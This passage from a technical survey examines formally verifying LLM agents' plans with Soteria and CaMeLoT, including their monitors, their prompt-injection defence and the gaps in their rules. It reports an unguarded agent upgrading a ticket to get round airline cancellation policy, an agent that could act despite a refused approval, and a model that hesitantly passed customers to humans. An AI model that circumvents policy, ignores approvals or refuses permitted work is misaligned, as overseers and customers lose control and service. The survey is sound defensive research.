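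The cook could use a fixed starting time if the guest's arrival were less uncertain. If the guest arrives between times *a* and *b*, the starting time *s* must satisfy

*b* − 10 ≤ *s* ≤ *a* − 5,

which is possible only if *b* − *a* is at most 5 minutes. For a guest who comes between 12:00 and 12:05, the cook can simply start at 11:55.

Earlier information helps too. Suppose the guest phones when leaving home, and the journey takes 15 to 20 minutes. The cook can start 10 minutes after the call, which is 5 to 10 minutes before the guest arrives. No start time fixed in advance would work, since the guest might leave at any time, but the schedule is now dynamically controllable.

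### Soteria

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, describe a system that checks a language model's plan before the agent calls any tool. Soteria works in five stages:

1. **Rules.** Once for each domain, a language model turns the written policy and the tool descriptions into formal rules and *contracts*, and people check and correct them. A tool's contract states what must be true before a call and what will be true of the result.
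2. **Planning.** For each request, the model writes a plan made of states and transitions. A transition makes at most one tool call. Its *guard*, a condition on data the agent has already collected, determines whether the agent may take it. The plan can also use *sub-plans*, standard procedures that Soteria has verified in advance. A plan ends either in an *accepting* state, where the task is complete, or in a *halting* state, where the agent can't safely continue.
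3. **Verification.** The program verifier Dafny checks the plan's contracts, progress and policy compliance.
4. **Repair.** If a check fails, the model receives a description of the problem and tries again, up to eight times. If no plan passes completely, the agent uses the one that came closest.
5. **Monitoring.** While the agent works, a monitor examines each tool call before it happens and blocks any that would break a rule. The agent can then look in the plan for another way forward.

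The verifier computes what the agent will know when it reaches each state. Let Σ(*s*) be a formula that describes every combination of values the plan's variables could have in state *s*, given the guards and tool results on the way there.

The *contract check* requires Σ(*s*) ∧ *g* ⇒ *P* for each tool call, where *g* is the guard and *P* is what the tool's contract requires. The *progress check* requires

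Σ(*s*) ⇒ (*g*₁ ∨ *g*₂ ∨ … ∨ *g*ₙ)

at every state with guarded exits, so that at least one guard is always true. A plan with one branch for "booked less than 24 hours ago" and another for "more than 24 hours ago" fails this check, because the agent would get stuck at exactly 24 hours. The progress check also rejects plans with intermediate states that no run could reach.

For the *policy check*, the verifier keeps a log of the tool calls along each path and tests the rules at every end state. Suppose a user wants to cancel a flight reservation. Under the model's plan, the agent looks up the reservation and cancels it if the user booked it within the last 24 hours. But the airline requires the agent to check first that the passenger hasn't flown part of the trip. The log for the path that cancels contains no such check before the cancellation, so Soteria rejects the plan while the reservation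 is still untouched.

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 in airline service, 114 in retail service and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with many tools. They compared it with an unguarded agent and three other safeguards. With Soteria, every model kept every formal rule in every task, while no alternative did so in more than 93% of tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model completed without breaking a rule, first with the best alternative and then with Soteria:

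| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 → 60.0 | 20.2 → 35.1 | 2.3 → 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 → 62.0 | 38.6 → 45.6 | 2.3 → 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 → 70.0 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 4.7 → 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 → 88.0 | 46.5 → 90.4 | 11.6 → 18.6 |

The Toolathlon results are weak. Ignoring whether it followed the rules, Claude Opus 4.6 finished 30.2% of those tasks without Soteria and fewer with it. Soteria also raised this model's cost per airline task from $0.32 to $0.80, because it makes a new plan each time the user replies.

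To find out which parts of Soteria matter, He and colleagues added them one at a time in the airline tasks:

| Setup | GPT-5.4-mini: success | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| Plus verification | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| Plus sub-plans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| Plus monitor | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

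Verification alone added two percentage points for one model and none for the other. The monitor made the largest difference, although the experiment doesn't show how well it would have worked with an unverified plan. In a further test, He and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini five times on the airline tasks and allowed only three planning retries. Soteria averaged 50.8%, and AgentSpec, which monitors an agent without giving it a plan, averaged 48.0%. The confidence intervals overlapped.

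Most of the retail improvement for Claude Opus 4.6 came from making it less hesitant. Without safeguards, the model often collected all the information it needed and then handed the customer to a human. It made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that called for one. With a plan that specified which change to make and when, it made the change in all of those tasks. This is a benefit of planning, but it isn't evidence that the plans prevented goal loss.

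### CaMeLoT

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of this kind to CaMeL, Google DeepMind's defence against *prompt injection*, where an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email. In CaMeL, one language model writes the whole plan as a short Python program from the user's request alone. A second model, which can't call tools, reads the untrusted material and returns data for the program to use.

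CaMeL applies its security rules at each tool call, so an agent may be most of the way through a task before CaMeL stops it. CaMeLoT checks the planning model's program before it runs. It turns the program into a finite-state machine, and the model checker nuXmv tests every path through the machine against rules written in branching-time logic. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives a description of that path and revises the program.

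In the first of three experiments, Nikolaou and colleagues rewrote CaMeL's rules for an existing benchmark so that CaMeLoT could check them in advance. This worked fully for 22 of the 28 security rules. Most disagreements between the two systems came from facts that nobody knows until the program runs, such as who has access to a file.

For the second experiment, Nikolaou and colleagues made up a security team whose agent investigates attacks, and wrote one safe plan and seven unsafe variants. One variant isolated a computer from the network before confirming that it was the affected one, and another opened an incident ticket but never resolved it. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The test shows that CaMeLoT can handle rules about the order of steps, but it is weak evidence of how often real plans break them, because the researchers deliberately chose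 rules that CaMeL could not check.

In the third, a language model extracted requirements from the user's request by choosing from a fixed list of forms, such as "after *a*, *b* must remain possible", and ordinary code translated its choices into logic. For 85 of 97 tasks, the model identified exactly the required actions. In 20 further cases, each with one correct and one faulty plan, CaMeLoT accepted every correct plan and rejected every faulty one.

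### Which tests do these tools perform?

The second test, Soteria's progress check, passes a plan if every branch has a next step or an end. A plan that cancels a traveller's flight, looks for a seat on a later one, and halts if there is none would pass, although it can leave the traveller with no flight. Halting is harmless only if the agent has changed nothing important by then or can undo its changes within acceptable limits.

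Soteria can check more if someone writes the goal into the rules. The verifier tests rules at halting states as well as accepting ones. If a rule required every run with a cancellation to include a new booking, it would reject this plan because of the branch that halts. It would accept a plan that books the new seat before it cancels the old one. Guards can use only data the agent has already collected, so the second plan would also meet the condition about knowledge in the fourth test. However, Soteria can't verify strong-cyclic plans because it rejects any plan with a loop.

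Even a plan that passes the fourth test protects an agent only if the agent follows it. In Soteria's normal mode, the agent may depart from the plan as long as it breaks no rule, and the monitor checks for missing follow-up steps only when the agent finishes. Unlike Agent-C, the monitor doesn't check whether the calls so far can still lead to an acceptable ending. An agent could therefore depart from a plan that guaranteed the goal and make the goal unreachable with a single permitted step. For high-stakes work, He and colleagues recommend Soteria's strict mode, which allows only the steps in a fully verified plan.

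CaMeLoT's rules come closer to the third and fourth tests. "On every path, the agent eventually isolates the computer" has the form of a guarantee. Another rule comes from a request to look through recent bank transactions and change the password if anything seems suspicious:

AG(*check transactions* ⇒ EF *change password*).

It requires that changing the password stays possible after the agent has checked the transactions. Nikolaou and colleagues remark that linear-time logic would have been enough for their examples. It is enough for the seven security rules but not for this one, because linear-time logic can't express that something remains possible.

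But CaMeLoT leaves out the conditions on branches and treats either branch as possible. When a rule must hold on every path, this makes the check cautious. It may reject a good plan because of a path that can't happen, but it won't miss a path that can. When a rule only has to hold on at least one path, it makes the check too lenient. A program that changes the password only "if 1 is greater than 2" would satisfy the rule above, although it never changes the password.

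CaMeLoT also checks only that the agent calls a tool, not whether the call works. A plan that cancels a flight and then calls the booking tool satisfies "the agent eventually calls the booking tool", even if no seats are left. To perform the third or fourth test properly, a checker needs a list of each call's possible outcomes, including "no seats left". It can then use the methods from synthesis and supervisory control for finding states from which the agent can't reach the goal.

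### When the rules are wrong

A plan can pass every check and still fail because the formal rules don't match what people meant. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) review 38 studies in *TOWARD SAFE LLM AGENTS* and conclude that writing the specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, had the right meaning. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main findings the lowest certainty rating.

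A formal check can do worse than asking the model directly. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 translate plans and their goals into a form that a model checker could read. Excluding the 6.87% of cases with unusable translations, the checker's verdicts scored 96.3 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalizes both rejecting valid plans and accepting invalid ones. GPT-5 scored 99.65 when it judged the plans directly. Some of its translations passed the model checker without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do.

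People who check the rules by hand also miss things. He et al. spent a few hours on the rules for each benchmark, but still found rules to correct and rules to add while auditing their results. Soteria's perfect score therefore means that the agents followed the formal rules, which may not cover the whole policy.

One of Soteria's own examples shows how its formal rules could allow a policy violation. An unguarded agent upgraded a customer's ticket to business class so that the customer would qualify to cancel it, a workaround that the airline's policy doesn't permit. Soteria's rules allow a cancellation if the agent has looked up the reservation, found that it is in business class, and confirmed that the passenger hasn't flown yet. An agent that upgraded the ticket and then looked it up again would satisfy these rules.

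CaMeLoT's security example has a similar gap. One rule is meant to ensure that a human approves before the agent isolates a computer, but it only requires the agent to have asked. In the safe plan, the agent asks for approval, then isolates the computer in the next line without checking the answer. Unless the approval tool waits for a yes, the agent would go ahead even after a refusal.

### When a tool doesn't do what its description promises

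Verification also relies on the tools' contracts. Soteria compares each tool's result with its contract and aborts the run if they don't match, but by then the tool has already acted. If a deletion tool removes more than its contract allows, the agent stops only after the files are gone.

Some mismatches never show up in a tool's result. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 418 lookup tools. Of the tools from servers and toolkits that limit how many records they return, about two in five gave no sign that more records might exist. In the retail benchmark tau-bench, a tool that finds customers by name and zip code returns only the first match. Soteria's retail tasks come from a later version of tau-bench, which has a tool of the same name.

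The problem doesn't arise in the original tasks because no two customers share both a name and a zip code. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the first. When the tool returned the added customer first, agents changed the wrong person's account in about a quarter of conversations. A verifier that relied on the contract "returns the customer's account" would have no basis for rejecting a plan that led to this error.

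A better prompt, monitor or verifier can't solve this problem by itself. Zhao and colleagues prove that if every lookup available to an agent returns the same results whether one record matches or two, the agent is equally likely in both cases to act before asking the user anything. The reasoning is the same as for the agent at the two doors. An added check can make the agent more cautious, but only by the same amount in both cases.

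Changing the tool worked. Zhao and colleagues wrote a version that requires the customer's street when two customers match, and returns an account only if the street matches too. When customers were truthful and knew their street, no agent changed the wrong account. The agents completed 66.5% of the tasks, about the same as the 66.0% they completed when only one customer matched.
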